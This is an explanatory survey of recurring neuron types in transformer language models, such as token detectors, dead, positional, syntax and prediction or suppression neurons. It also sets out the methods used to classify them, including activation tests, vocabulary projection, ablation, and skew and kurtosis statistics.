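# Types of recurring neurons in language models and how they are classified

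## What a neuron in a language model reads and writes

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Nearly all current ones are transformers, a 2017 architecture, and much of a transformer's computation happens in small units called neurons. Even a small model has tens of thousands of them. Training sets their connections, and nobody assigns them functions, yet some neurons behave so similarly, both within a model and between models, that researchers have sorted them into families. These include token detectors, which fire on one particular word, and prediction and suppression neurons, which raise or lower the scores of a group of words. Entropy neurons change how confident the prediction is, while enrichment and depletion neurons strengthen or weaken whatever they respond to.

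Researchers have defined these families in different ways. Some look at the text that makes a neuron fire, some at its effect on the prediction or at how the text and the effect are related, and some at which task the model does worse on when they switch the neuron off. What a neuron computes explains why the same neuron can get a different label from each approach.

### The residual stream

Transformers process text as tokens, which are words, word fragments and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much neuron research, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2) and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021)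 calls this running total the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel between layers. The stream itself does no processing, and what a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

A language model alternates between attention layers and feed-forward layers, also known as MLP layers. Attention layers move information from the streams of earlier tokens into the stream of the current one. Feed-forward layers contain the neurons and work on one position at a time, so a neuron can respond to a word from three sentences back only if attention has already brought some information about that word to the current position.

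The model normalises the stream before a layer reads it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard method, layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. Llama 2 uses a variant, RMSNorm, that skips the subtraction. With either method, a neuron responds to the direction of the stream vector and hardly at all to its length.

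### The ordinary neuron

An ordinary neuron consists of two vectors and a number: input weights w_in, output weights w_out and a bias b. Given the normalised stream x, it computes an activation

a = σ(w_in · x + b)

and adds a × w_out to the stream. The dot product w_in · x is large when the stream points the same way as the input weights, so the input weights fix what the neuron detects. The bias sets how much of it the neuron needs before it fires.

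Here σ is the activation function. The original transformer used ReLU, which returns its argument if positive and zero otherwise. GELU multiplies its argument z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Its curve looks like ReLU with a smoothed corner, but it dips slightly below zero for negative arguments.

A whole feed-forward layer is the sum of its neurons' contributions:

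FFN(x) = a_1 w_out,1 + a_2 w_out,2 + … + a_n w_out,n

plus a constant bias vector, which many recent models leave out. Neurons in the same layer have no influence on each other; their outputs simply add up. A layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. That makes 3,072 per layer in the smallest GPT-2 and 36,864 across its twelve layers.

Any direction in the hidden layer might carry meaning, but researchers usually single out neurons because of the activation function, as Ferrando and colleagues explain. Without one, you could rotate the hidden layer arbitrarily, undo the rotation in the output weights, and get exactly the same network, so no individual unit would be special. An activation function that acts on each unit separately breaks this symmetry and makes training more likely to align meaningful features with single neurons. The residual stream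 has no such function acting on its coordinates, so there is no similar reason to expect any one coordinate to be meaningful. Even in the hidden layer, this alignment is not guaranteed, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

### The gated neuron

Most recent models use a more complicated unit. It has a third vector, the gate weights w_gate, and its activation is a product:

a = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

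Swish(z) is z times the sigmoid of z, and its curve is much like GELU's. The combination is called SwiGLU, or GeGLU if GELU replaces Swish. The neuron then adds a × w_out to the stream as before.

Gerstner and Schütze (2025) explain in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that the multiplication lets a gated neuron either add or subtract a large multiple of its output weights. An ordinary neuron can make a large change to the stream in only one direction, because its activation is either positive or close to zero. Suppose the gate product w_gate · x is 2, which Swish turns into about 1.76. If w_in · x is 1, the gated neuron adds 1.76 times its output weights; if w_in · x is −1, it subtracts the same amount. Swish also dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, so a weakly negative gate product reverses the sign of the activation. This occasionally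 matters, and Gerstner and Schütze found a neuron in OLMo-7B that relies on it.

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested gating, a technique older than the transformer, by comparing gated layers with ordinary ones in T5, a Google text-to-text model. A gated layer has three weight matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut the neurons per gated layer from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the model the same size. After full pre-training, log-perplexity on held-out text (lower is better) was 1.677 with ReLU and 1.679 with GELU in ordinary layers, and 1.636 with SwiGLU and 1.633 with GeGLU in gated layers. Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement, and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood.

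The type of neuron roughly separates model generations. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the families that adopted SwiGLU, and the twelve models in Gerstner and Schütze's study add OLMo, Mistral and Yi to that list. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) uses Gemma and T5 v1.1 as test cases for GeGLU.

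| Neuron | Activation | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ReLU | original transformer, OPT |
| Ordinary | GELU | GPT-2, Pythia |
| Gated | SwiGLU | PaLM, Llama, Qwen, OLMo, Mistral, Yi |
| Gated | GeGLU | Gemma, T5 v1.1 |

Much of the work on neuron families used models from the top two rows, so its results may not carry over to gated neurons.

### From the stream to the next token

After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding W_U, a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. This gives each token a score, its logit. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each by their total, which turns them into probabilities:

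p = softmax(W_U LayerNorm(x))

The stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, so the logits are also a sum if the divisor in the normalisation is treated as a constant. A neuron with activation a adds a × (W_U w_out) to them. The product W_U w_out is the neuron's vocabulary projection, which can be computed from the weights alone. It has one number per token, positive for tokens that the neuron raises when its activation is positive and negative for those it lowers. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues call this number the token's static score and the activation the dynamic coefficient (*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, 2022). Because softmax exponentiates the logits, the neuron in effect multiplies each token's probability by e^(activation × score), before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

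Reversing the signs of both w_in and w_out doesn't change a gated neuron's behaviour, but it reverses the neuron's whole vocabulary projection. To tell whether such a neuron promotes or suppresses a group of words, one therefore needs to know the usual sign of its activation as well as its projection.

The projection is most reliable for neurons in the last layer, because only the final normalisation comes between their output and the unembedding. Even that can matter, since a neuron that lengthens the residual stream in a direction that the unembedding maps to zero will shrink all the logits together. An earlier neuron's output also feeds into later layers, which may amplify it, cancel it or turn it into something else. Earlier layers may also represent tokens in different directions from those the unembedding uses.

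Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) examined this last problem in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. They applied the unembedding to the stream at intermediate layers, a technique called the logit lens, and compared the results with the model's final prediction. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average distribution over tokens was off by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the small model Pythia 160M differs from Pythia 12B by only 0.0068 bits. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top-ranked token was often the input token. The experiment tested whole streams rather than single neurons, but a neuron's vocabulary projection rests on the same assumption, so it is a weak guide in early layers.

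Ablation avoids the assumption. The researcher fixes a neuron's activation at zero, or at its average, runs the model again and measures what changes. This captures all of the neuron's effects on the output, including those through later layers. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) also fixes activations at a series of values and deletes a neuron's contribution from the input of a particular attention head. The paper notes that models often compute the same thing along several paths, so an ablation that changes nothing doesn't prove that the neuron played no part in the computation.

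### Curve detectors and key-value memories

Researchers first sorted neurons into families in image models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Each of these neurons fires for curves in one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. When the researchers rotated an image, one detector's activation gradually fell as its neighbour's rose. They could also set the weights by hand, based on their account of how the detectors work, and closely mimic the originals. They found curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully. They also proposed that similar features form across models in general, but labelled this claim speculative.

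For language models, the starting point was *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020). Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, but their function was largely unknown at the time. The paper treats each neuron as an entry in a memory. The neuron's input weights are a key that matches some pattern in the text, and its output weights are a value that the layer adds to its output in proportion to the match.

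To test the keys, the researchers randomly sampled 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, ten from each layer. They collected the 25 text prefixes that activated each neuron most and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. One neuron in the first layer fired on text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer fired on text about TV shows. Surface patterns, such as a shared last word, dominated the lower layers, while topics were more common in the upper ones. A pattern had to appear in only three of the 25 prefixes, which is a fairly low bar, and the test covered only each neuron's strongest activations.

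The evidence that values match their keys is thinner. The researchers checked whether the top token in a neuron's vocabulary projection was the token that came next in the example that activated the neuron most. In layers 1 to 10, it almost never was. From layer 11 the rate climbed to 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but there was still no match for nearly all neurons. A single neuron also doesn't usually determine a layer's top token. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from the top token of every neuron in it.

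Geva and colleagues examined the values more closely in a 2022 paper. Annotators read the 30 highest-scoring tokens of each sampled neuron and looked for concepts that connected them, such as pronouns or drinks. They could connect 55% of the tokens to a concept in the Wikipedia model and 37% in GPT-2, compared with 23% and 16% for random vectors. In a causal test, forcing ten GPT-2 neurons whose top tokens were words like "safe" and "thank" to activate cut the share of toxic completions from 58.5% to 30.8%, though the text became somewhat less fluent. Geva and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers mainly promote tokens and seldom suppress them. Gurnee and colleagues later amended this after finding many neurons near the end of GPT-2 that suppress tokens.

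The memory view is still in use. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares it with sparse autoencoders, a newer method that learns its own units instead of using neurons.

### An invented neuron with three labels

A made-up model with three tokens and a three-dimensional stream shows how the labels can differ for the same neuron. The unembedding rows are (1, 0, 0) for "school", (0, 1, 0) for "district" and (0, 0, 1) for "the". Each token also enters the stream as that same vector (GPT-2 likewise uses one matrix for both purposes), and the example ignores normalisation. The neuron uses ReLU, with input weights (1, 0, 0), bias −0.5 and output weights (−0.6, 0.8, 0).

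When the current token is "school", the stream is (1, 0, 0). The activation is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the neuron writes 0.5 × (−0.6, 0.8, 0) = (−0.3, 0.4, 0). The logit of "school" falls by 0.3, from 1 to 0.7, and that of "district" rises by 0.4, from 0 to 0.4. After softmax, the probability that the next token is "school" again drops from 58% to 45%, and the probability that it is "district" rises from 21% to 33%. ("The" also gains a point, although the neuron doesn't change its logit, because probabilities must sum to one.)

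For "district" and "the", the sum inside the ReLU is −0.5, so the activation is zero. The neuron fires only on "school", so someone who studies inputs would call it a token detector. Its vocabulary projection, (−0.6, 0.8, 0), shows that it promotes one token and suppresses another. Comparing its two weight vectors gives a third classification. Both have length 1, so their cosine is their dot product, −0.6. The neuron partly erases the direction it detects, which makes it a depletion neuron. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues noticed real neurons with strongly negative cosines and suggested that they might be deleting information from the stream to free up room.

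All three labels are correct, and none follows from the others. If the output weights were (0.6, 0.8, 0), the neuron would still detect "school", but it would promote both words and its cosine would be +0.6, making it an enrichment neuron. If instead the output weights stayed the same and the input weights were (0, 0, 1), the neuron would fire on "the" and have the same effect on the vocabulary as before, but its cosine would be zero.

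## Classifying neurons by what makes them fire

The most direct way to classify a neuron is by what it detects. A neuron's activation depends only on its input from the residual stream, so a researcher can run a model over a large body of text, record when each neuron fires and look for what those moments have in common. This works even in early layers, where the vocabulary projection is a weak guide, because it doesn't depend on how later layers use the neuron's output. Anyone can also check the resulting labels on new text. For example, a neuron that detects the word "weather" should fire whenever the word appears, and only then.

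The graduate students in Geva and colleagues' study read only the 25 passages that activated each neuron most, so the study didn't show what the neurons did on other text. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) recorded whether each neuron fired on each of more than 5 million tokens from Wikipedia, maths problems, Hacker News, Reddit and computer code. They studied OPT, a family of models that Meta released in 2022, in sizes from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so an inactive neuron's value is exactly zero and researchers don't have to choose a threshold for firing. The method needs no training or ablation, and the researchers ran even the largest model on a single GPU by loading one layer at a time.

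### Token detectors

A token detector fires if and only if the current token is one of a few given tokens. Voita and colleagues turned this definition into a test with three steps:

1. Find the neurons for which one to five tokens account for at least 95% of activations.
2. Among those tokens, keep the ones that make the neuron fire at least 95% of the times they appear.
3. If the remaining tokens still account for at least 95% of the neuron's activations, count it as a token detector.

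(They left out the marker that opens every text, because it accounts for most of the activations of many neurons.)

Suppose "school" appears 1,000 times in the text, and a neuron fires on 980 of those occurrences and on 20 other tokens. It passes the test, because 98% of its activations fall on "school" and it fires on 98% of the occurrences of "school". Now suppose another neuron fires on "bank" only in passages about money, which account for half of the word's occurrences. All its activations fall on one token, but it fails the second step because it misses the other half. The test therefore excludes neurons that depend on context, however specialised they are.

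In the 66B model, 5,351 neurons pass this strict test for token detectors, about 0.2% of the roughly 2.4 million total. Most respond to several variants of one word, such as "weather" with and without a capital or a preceding space, which are separate tokens in OPT's vocabulary. Larger models have more detectors. In smaller models, the number per layer rises with depth and then falls, whereas models with 13 billion parameters or more already have many in the first layer.

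In the 66B model, the detectors in any one layer cover at most about 1,500 tokens, but those in all layers together cover more than 10,000, roughly a fifth of the vocabulary. Most of the tokens that a layer covers are not covered by any earlier layer. Voita and colleagues compare the layers to an ensemble, in which each member handles different cases instead of refining the previous member's output. They cite earlier experiments in which dropping or reordering a transformer's layers did little damage.

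The same approach extends to longer sequences, called n-grams. For trigrams, sequences of three tokens, the researchers allowed up to 50 triggers per neuron and kept both 95% thresholds. Again, larger models had more detectors and each layer covered mostly new trigrams. Coverage jumped sharply at 30 billion parameters. Some of these neurons may just be token detectors. For example, if a rare token appears in only 40 different trigrams, a neuron that detects the token also passes the trigram test.

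These counts are all for models from 2022, and there seems to be no published count of token detectors for a model from 2025 or 2026. Most current models use gated neurons, whose activations are almost never exactly zero, so a recount would first need a threshold for firing. The original test would still work on a few newer models, such as Nemotron-H-8B, which squares the output of ReLU and so keeps its exact zeros. *BitSparse* (2026) measured that model's activations and found that 92.7% were zero.

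### Detectors that write against their triggers

Voita and colleagues used the vocabulary projection, which ranks tokens by how much a neuron promotes them, to find out what token detectors do once they fire. Earlier work had concentrated on the top of this ranking. Voita and colleagues also looked at the bottom, where they often found the tokens that had triggered the neuron.

One detector in layer 1 of the 66B model fires on "title" and its variants. It promotes "holder", "holders" and "sponsor", which might well come next, and the token it lowers most is "title". A detector in layer 5 fires on "weather", promotes "patterns" and "conditions", and lowers "weather". In layer 10, a neuron much like the invented one in the previous section fires on "school", promotes "girl", "boy" and "district", and lowers "school". The tokens a neuron lowers don't always exactly match the ones it fires on.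 Another layer 10 neuron fires on "he", "him" and "himself", but the tokens it lowers most are forms of "his".

More than 80% of the 66B model's token detectors have output weights that point away from their triggers. If output weights were unrelated to triggers, we would expect about half to do so.

The residual stream holds the current token's embedding at the first layer and has to encode a prediction of the next token by the last, so the current token's identity must fade along the way. A detector that fires on "school" and subtracts some of the "school" direction reduces that component directly. The same output vector also promotes likely next tokens, so the subtraction isn't just a side effect of adding something unrelated. Voita and colleagues therefore concluded that the model removes the information explicitly, and they believed this was the first known example of a mechanism specialised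 for removal. Researchers had generally assumed that the removal was implicit, with each layer adding information about the next token until it obscured the original.

The vocabulary projection is usually hard to trust this early in a model, but there is some reason to trust it here, at least for the suppressed tokens. Belrose and colleagues' logit-lens results for OPT 125M suggest that the residual stream represents the current token in roughly the direction the unembedding uses, so subtracting that direction should weaken the token's representation. Which tokens the neurons promote is less certain, because later layers may transform the neurons' output.

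The purpose of the subtraction is also uncertain. Text rarely contains the same token twice in a row, so lowering the current token's score helps prediction whether or not it frees up room in the stream. Gerstner and Schütze describe these neurons as suppressing repetitions. Ablating the detectors and checking how long the token's identity remains in the stream would help separate the two explanations, but Voita and colleagues didn't do this.

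Evidence from newer models is mixed. Gerstner and Schütze found that depletion neurons, which subtract the direction they detect, sit mostly in the late layers of 12 gated models, and they question whether the suppression seen in OPT's early layers generalizes to other models. They add that their measure differs from the one used on OPT because it compares a neuron's weights with each other, so a token detector that suppresses the token that triggers it may or may not be a depletion neuron.

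Removal in general does seem common, though. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer partly reversed the contribution of the one before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The pattern was absent at the start of training and grew stronger over time. It didn't appear in GPT-2 or Phi. These are whole layers, including attention, and they reverse the previous layer's output rather than the original token. The result therefore makes explicit removal more plausible but doesn't confirm that token detectors carry it out.

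### Dead neurons

Many of OPT's neurons never fired. For this count, Voita and colleagues used over 20 million tokens, adding European Parliament proceedings, legal texts, PubMed abstracts and Stack Exchange posts. Larger models have more of these dead neurons, and in some layers of the 66B model they make up more than 70% of the total. The dead neurons are in the first half of the network, and the remaining neurons fire most rarely in the layers with the most dead ones.

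Their explanation is that early layers deal with a limited number of shallow patterns, mostly words and short phrases. A large model can give many of these patterns a neuron each and still leave some neurons unused. Later layers deal with finer distinctions of meaning, which far outnumber the neurons, so all the neurons are used.

Some of these neurons may not be dead, because a neuron that fires once in a hundred million tokens would probably not have fired during the test. Voita and colleagues accept this and argue that such a neuron would also support their explanation, since it would be reserved for one very rare pattern. They may be right, but the count then can't be used to distinguish unused neurons from extremely specialised ones.

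The explanation also has an exception within the OPT family. The 350M model has no dead neurons, and its neurons, unlike those in the other sizes, don't respond to small sets of tokens. It applies layer normalisation after the attention and feed-forward blocks, whereas the other sizes apply it before. This seemingly minor difference may therefore determine whether dead neurons and token detectors appear.

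Researchers have since counted dead neurons in other models, using looser definitions where activations are never exactly zero. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, checked the first, middle and last layers and called a neuron dead if its activation stayed between −0.1 and 0.1 across five datasets, except in OPT, where they required exact zeros. Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Aurora*, called a neuron dead if its learning signal was, by their measure, under 1% of the layer's average and its typical activation was under 5% of the layer's median.

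| Model | Layers | Dead neurons | Count by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B | the worst layers | over 70% | Voita and colleagues |
| OPT-6.7B | first | 23% | Singh and Sajjad |
| Phi-2 | first | 21.5% | Singh and Sajjad |
| Llama-2-7B | first | 0.05% | Singh and Sajjad |
| Mistral-7B | first | 0.02% | Singh and Sajjad |
| Qwen2.5 3B and 7B | first | 0% | Singh and Sajjad |
| Rnj-1 (8.3B) | all | 1.1% | Dewulf and colleagues |
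| Laguna-XS.2 (33.4B) | first | 28.6% | Dewulf and colleagues |

Dead neurons also occur in models that don't use ReLU. Phi-2, which uses GELU, has many, and Rnj-1, which is gated, has more than 5,600, mostly in its first ten layers. Llama, Mistral and Qwen are also gated but have almost none in the layers that Singh and Sajjad checked.

Dewulf and colleagues attribute the dead neurons in the last two models in the table to Muon, a recent optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training). Muon can give some neurons persistently tiny updates, after which they stop learning. When the researchers trained their own models with a variant that evens out the updates, the dead neurons disappeared and the models predicted held-out text better, which suggests that some capacity had gone unused under Muon. In Rnj-1, almost exactly the same neurons were dead on web text, code and maths,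 so they are unlikely to be neurons that fire only on a particular subject. The researchers describe their results on these published models as preliminary. OPT predates Muon, so its dead neurons must have another cause.

Neurons can also become inactive as a side effect of training a model to need less computation when it runs. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes models trained with a penalty on activations for this purpose. At the recommended penalty, more than 30% of neurons stayed inactive for a whole training step of about a million tokens.

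### Positional neurons

While counting dead neurons, Voita and colleagues noticed some that fired only at the first few positions of a text, whatever the text was about. They went on to search for neurons whose firing depends on position, using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For texts of T tokens (here 2,048), it is

I = (1/T) Σ [ f_pos · log(f_pos / f) + (1 − f_pos) · log((1 − f_pos) / (1 − f)) ]

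where the sum runs over all positions, f_pos is how often the neuron fires at a given position and f is how often it fires overall. If a neuron fires equally often everywhere, f_pos always equals f and the result is zero. If it always fires in the first half of a text and never in the second, the result is log 2, or 0.69 with natural logarithms, which is the maximum.

The researchers counted a neuron as positional if I exceeded 0.05. This cut-off is lenient for neurons that fire often and strict for those that fire rarely. A neuron that fires 70% of the time in the first half of a text and 30% in the second scores 0.08 and passes, although whether it fires at any given position still depends largely on something else. A neuron that always fires at the first ten positions and nowhere else scores only 0.03, even though position completely determines when it fires. The cut-off may therefore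 exclude some of the neurons that prompted the search.

Among the neurons that passed, the clearest were oscillatory neurons, which switch on and off repeatedly along the text. The strongest do so at the same positions in both encyclopedia articles and code. The second layer of the 125M model has ten oscillatory neurons with similar patterns, each shifted slightly from the next. Together they cover every position, and none is redundant. Other positional neurons switch only once, firing only before or only after a certain point, and some fire more often or less often as the text goes on.

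Oscillatory neurons are the most common positional type in models below 6.7 billion parameters and are absent from the larger ones. Voita and colleagues interpret this as a sign that stronger models rely less on absolute position. Positional neurons don't fit well with the idea that feed-forward layers act as key-value memories, since they don't respond to any pattern in the text and their output weights don't seem to promote any meaningful set of tokens.

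This family may not carry over to newer models, because many of them encode position differently. OPT and GPT-2 add a vector for each position to the stream at the start, so a neuron can read position directly. Many newer models use rotary encoding (RoPE), which rotates the vectors that attention compares and adds nothing to the stream. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) describes a test on a model with both kinds of encoding. After the second layer, deleting the position vector from the activations did no more harm than deleting a random vector of the same length. In a model with only position vectors, deleting them did more harm than deleting a random vector at every layer.

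RoPE models could still have positional neurons. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the fifth token can attend to far fewer tokens than the thousandth. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) explains how this alone makes attention weights depend on absolute position. Voita and colleagues also trained a 125M model without positional encoding, and it still developed positional neurons, but no oscillatory ones. The model with positional encoding did have oscillatory neurons after 300,000 training batches, though not after 50,000 or 150,000. If RoPE models have positional neurons, they might be of the coarser kinds.

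### Six families in GPT-2

The on/off test used for OPT doesn't measure how strongly a neuron fires, and it doesn't transfer directly to GPT-2, whose GELU neurons rarely output exactly zero. Gurnee and colleagues used a graded measure instead. They selected neurons with close counterparts in models trained from other random seeds, inspected many by hand, and then wrote several hundred automated tests based on what they saw.

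Each test is a yes-or-no label for every token in the text. Some labels came from the vocabulary, such as whether a token is all capitals or contains a digit. Others came from spaCy, a software package that tags parts of speech and other grammatical features. The score of a label is the share of the variance in a neuron's activation that disappears once the label is known:

score = 1 − [ (1 − β) · σ²(v | y = 0) + β · σ²(v | y = 1) ] / σ²(v)

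Here v is the neuron's activation, y is the label, β is the fraction of tokens with y = 1 and σ² is the variance. The numerator is the variance that remains within the two groups of tokens. If the label perfectly predicts the activation, no variance remains and the score is 1. An irrelevant label scores about 0.

A neuron might respond to a single word that makes up 1% of the text. Its activation averages 3 on that word, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 0 elsewhere, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The variance within the groups is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0124, the total variance is about 0.10, and the label scores 0.88. If the neuron responds just as strongly to a second, unrelated word of the same frequency, the score of the first word's label drops to 0.46, because half of the large activations now occur on the other word. The measure gives a lower score to a label that covers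 only part of what a neuron does, a gap that a reader of top examples could easily miss.

Gurnee and colleagues describe six common families. The depths below are mainly for GPT2-medium, which has 24 layers, numbered from 0.

| Family | What makes it fire | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | one particular word or part of a word | mostly the first two layers |
| Alphabet | a single letter and, more weakly, tokens that begin with it | a subclass of unigram neurons |
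| Previous-token | a property of the token before the current one, such as containing a comma | most often layers 4 to 6 |
| Position | where the token is in the text | layers 0 to 2 |
| Syntax | grammatical features such as negation, plurals and verb forms | spread throughout |
| Semantic | a topic or kind of text, such as medicine or places in Canada | not reported |

Unigram neurons were the most common type. Voita and colleagues call them token detectors, though this test is less strict. Many have near duplicates that fire on the same word but treat its variants differently. For example, some respond more to "an" as a separate word, and others to the same letters inside a longer word. The stream already starts with the token's embedding, but Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the embedding can't hold all the information the model needs about a token, and that unigram neurons in effect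 extend it.

For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, there is at least one alphabet neuron with counterparts in the other models.

The researchers discovered previous-token neurons by chance. They noticed one neuron that depended only on the preceding token, then reran their unigram tests with every label shifted by one position and found many more. These neurons may appear a few layers in because attention must first copy information about the previous token into the current token's stream. The researchers also looked for position neurons, using Voita and colleagues' mutual-information method, and found a similar variety of patterns.

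Later papers also report individual syntactic neurons. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) identifies one neuron in the second layer of Pythia 1.4B, a 2023 model, that separates "and" from other tokens, another in that layer that separates punctuation, and a third that is selective for determiners such as "the". *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives the example of a late-layer neuron that fires before forms of the verb "be" in several languages. These cases are hand-picked, so they can't show how many syntactic neurons newer models have.

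### What input labels miss

The size of each family partly reflects how easy its labels were to write. A program can easily check whether a token is "on" or whether a verb is in the past tense, but not whether a passage is about regret. For semantic neurons, Gurnee and colleagues had to rely on hand-labelled topics and on each passage's source (medical abstracts, for example) within the Pile, the mixed text collection on which they ran the models. They acknowledge that this left many interpretable neurons unclassified. Unigram neurons may therefore appear to be the largest family in GPT-2 only because the tests were best at finding them.

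Labels based on nearby words also work best near the input. *ADAG* (2026) takes 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and traces their activations back to the tokens responsible, using the 20 passages that activated each neuron most. The eight preceding tokens explained most of the firing only in the first three layers, and the causes lay increasingly further back in later layers. If researchers recounted token and trigram detectors in such a model, they would therefore probably find them near the start and leave most of the network without a label.

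*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) tested whether neurons distinguish between senses of the same word, such as the two meanings of "bank". In models with 12 layers, including GPT-2, fewer than 1% of the neurons in any layer did. This makes it easier to label neurons by word form, but a neuron labelled "bank" usually doesn't distinguish riverbanks from financial banks. A label based on a neuron's strongest activations also may not fit its weaker ones.

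The main limitation of classifying neurons by what makes them fire is that it doesn't show what they do next. A neuron that fires on "weather" can promote "patterns" or lower the score of "weather" itself. Voita and colleagues discovered this only by examining the output weights. Their 5,351 detectors all passed the same firing test, but more than 80% of them lower the scores of their triggers.

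## Classifying neurons by the words they promote or suppress

A neuron in the last few layers can affect little besides the next-token prediction, so researchers can classify it by the tokens whose scores it changes, regardless of what makes it fire. They can find those tokens with the vocabulary projection without running the model, so the labels don't depend on a choice of text. Gurnee and colleagues compare these neurons to an animal's motor neurons because they are easier to understand as carrying out an action than as representing something in the input.

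### The " an" neuron

Entrants in an interpretability hackathon found an early example in 2023, when they studied how GPT-2 Large chooses between "a" and "an". The right choice depends on the following word, which the model hasn't produced yet. In their prompt, someone picks a pear from a pear tree, then climbs an apple tree and picks something else. The model gave " an" (the space is part of the token) a probability of 64%. When they changed "apple" to "lemon", it predicted " a".

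They then used activation patching, which means running the model on one prompt while copying in activations from another. They ran the lemon prompt and replaced the activations of single neurons in layer 31 (of 36) with those from the apple prompt. Patching neuron 892 alone recovered 50% of the apple prompt's gap between the logits of " an" and " a", while patching the whole layer recovered 49%.

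The neuron raises the model's score for " an" directly, rather than by lowering " a" or activating a later neuron. Its output weights have a far larger dot product with the vector for " an" than with the vectors for ordinary words such as " any" and " had". The pattern also held beyond the original prompt. In about 10 million tokens of varied text, " an" was the model's top prediction more often when the neuron fired more strongly, and always at the highest activations.

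Few neurons correspond this closely to a single token. The same team searched the weights for a neuron that predicts " though" and found one in layer 28, but its activation tracked predictions of " though" much less closely. The neuron also promoted " however". The team got clearer results by looking for exclusive pairs, in which the neuron and token have a much larger product with each other than either has with any other token or neuron. In all of the top five pairs, the neuron's activation correlated strongly with predictions of its token. But the " though" neuron, which promotes a small group of related words, is more like the neuron families that researchers later defined.

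### Skew and kurtosis as tests

Gurnee and colleagues define three families of neurons by the shape of their vocabulary projections. A prediction neuron raises the logits of a small, coherent set of tokens and leaves most others unchanged. A suppression neuron lowers the logits of a similarly small, coherent set. A partition neuron raises the logits of one part of the vocabulary and lowers those of the rest.

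Three statistics can pick these shapes out automatically. If z is a token's entry in the projection, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the entries, then

variance = average of (z − μ)²

skew = average of (z − μ)³ / σ³

kurtosis = average of (z − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

Kurtosis is high when a few tokens lie far from the mean and the rest lie close to it. Skew is positive if the outlying tokens are mostly above the mean and negative if they are mostly below. A normal distribution has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. (Some papers subtract 3 from the kurtosis, so that a normal distribution scores 0.)

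Suppose a vocabulary has 1,000 tokens and a neuron raises ten of them by 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. The mean effect is 0.01 and the standard deviation is about 0.0995, so the ten tokens are 9.95 standard deviations above the mean. They make up 1% of the vocabulary, so they contribute 0.01 × 9.95³, or about 9.8, to the skew and 0.01 × 9.95⁴, or about 98, to the kurtosis. The other 990 tokens contribute almost nothing to either.

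| Effect on 1,000 tokens | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis | Family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 raised by 1 | 0.0099 | 9.8 | 98 | prediction |
| 10 lowered by 1 | 0.0099 | −9.8 | 98 | suppression |
| 500 raised by 1, 500 lowered by 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | partition |
| 10 raised by 1, 10 lowered by 1 | 0.02 | 0 | 50 | none of the three |

The even split has the lowest kurtosis any distribution can have, so partition neurons need a separate test for high variance. The scheme misses the neuron in the last row, which acts on a few tokens as sharply as the neurons in the first two rows but has zero skew because its positive and negative effects cancel. This gap matters in practice because many token detectors in OPT promote likely next words and suppress the word that triggered them.

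Skew and kurtosis also don't measure the size of the effect. A neuron that raised the ten tokens by 0.001 would get the same scores as one that raised them by 1. Neither statistic shows whether the ten tokens have anything in common. To find out, Gurnee and colleagues reran the automated tests they had used on activations, this time measuring the share of variance in the projection that a label such as "is a year" explains.

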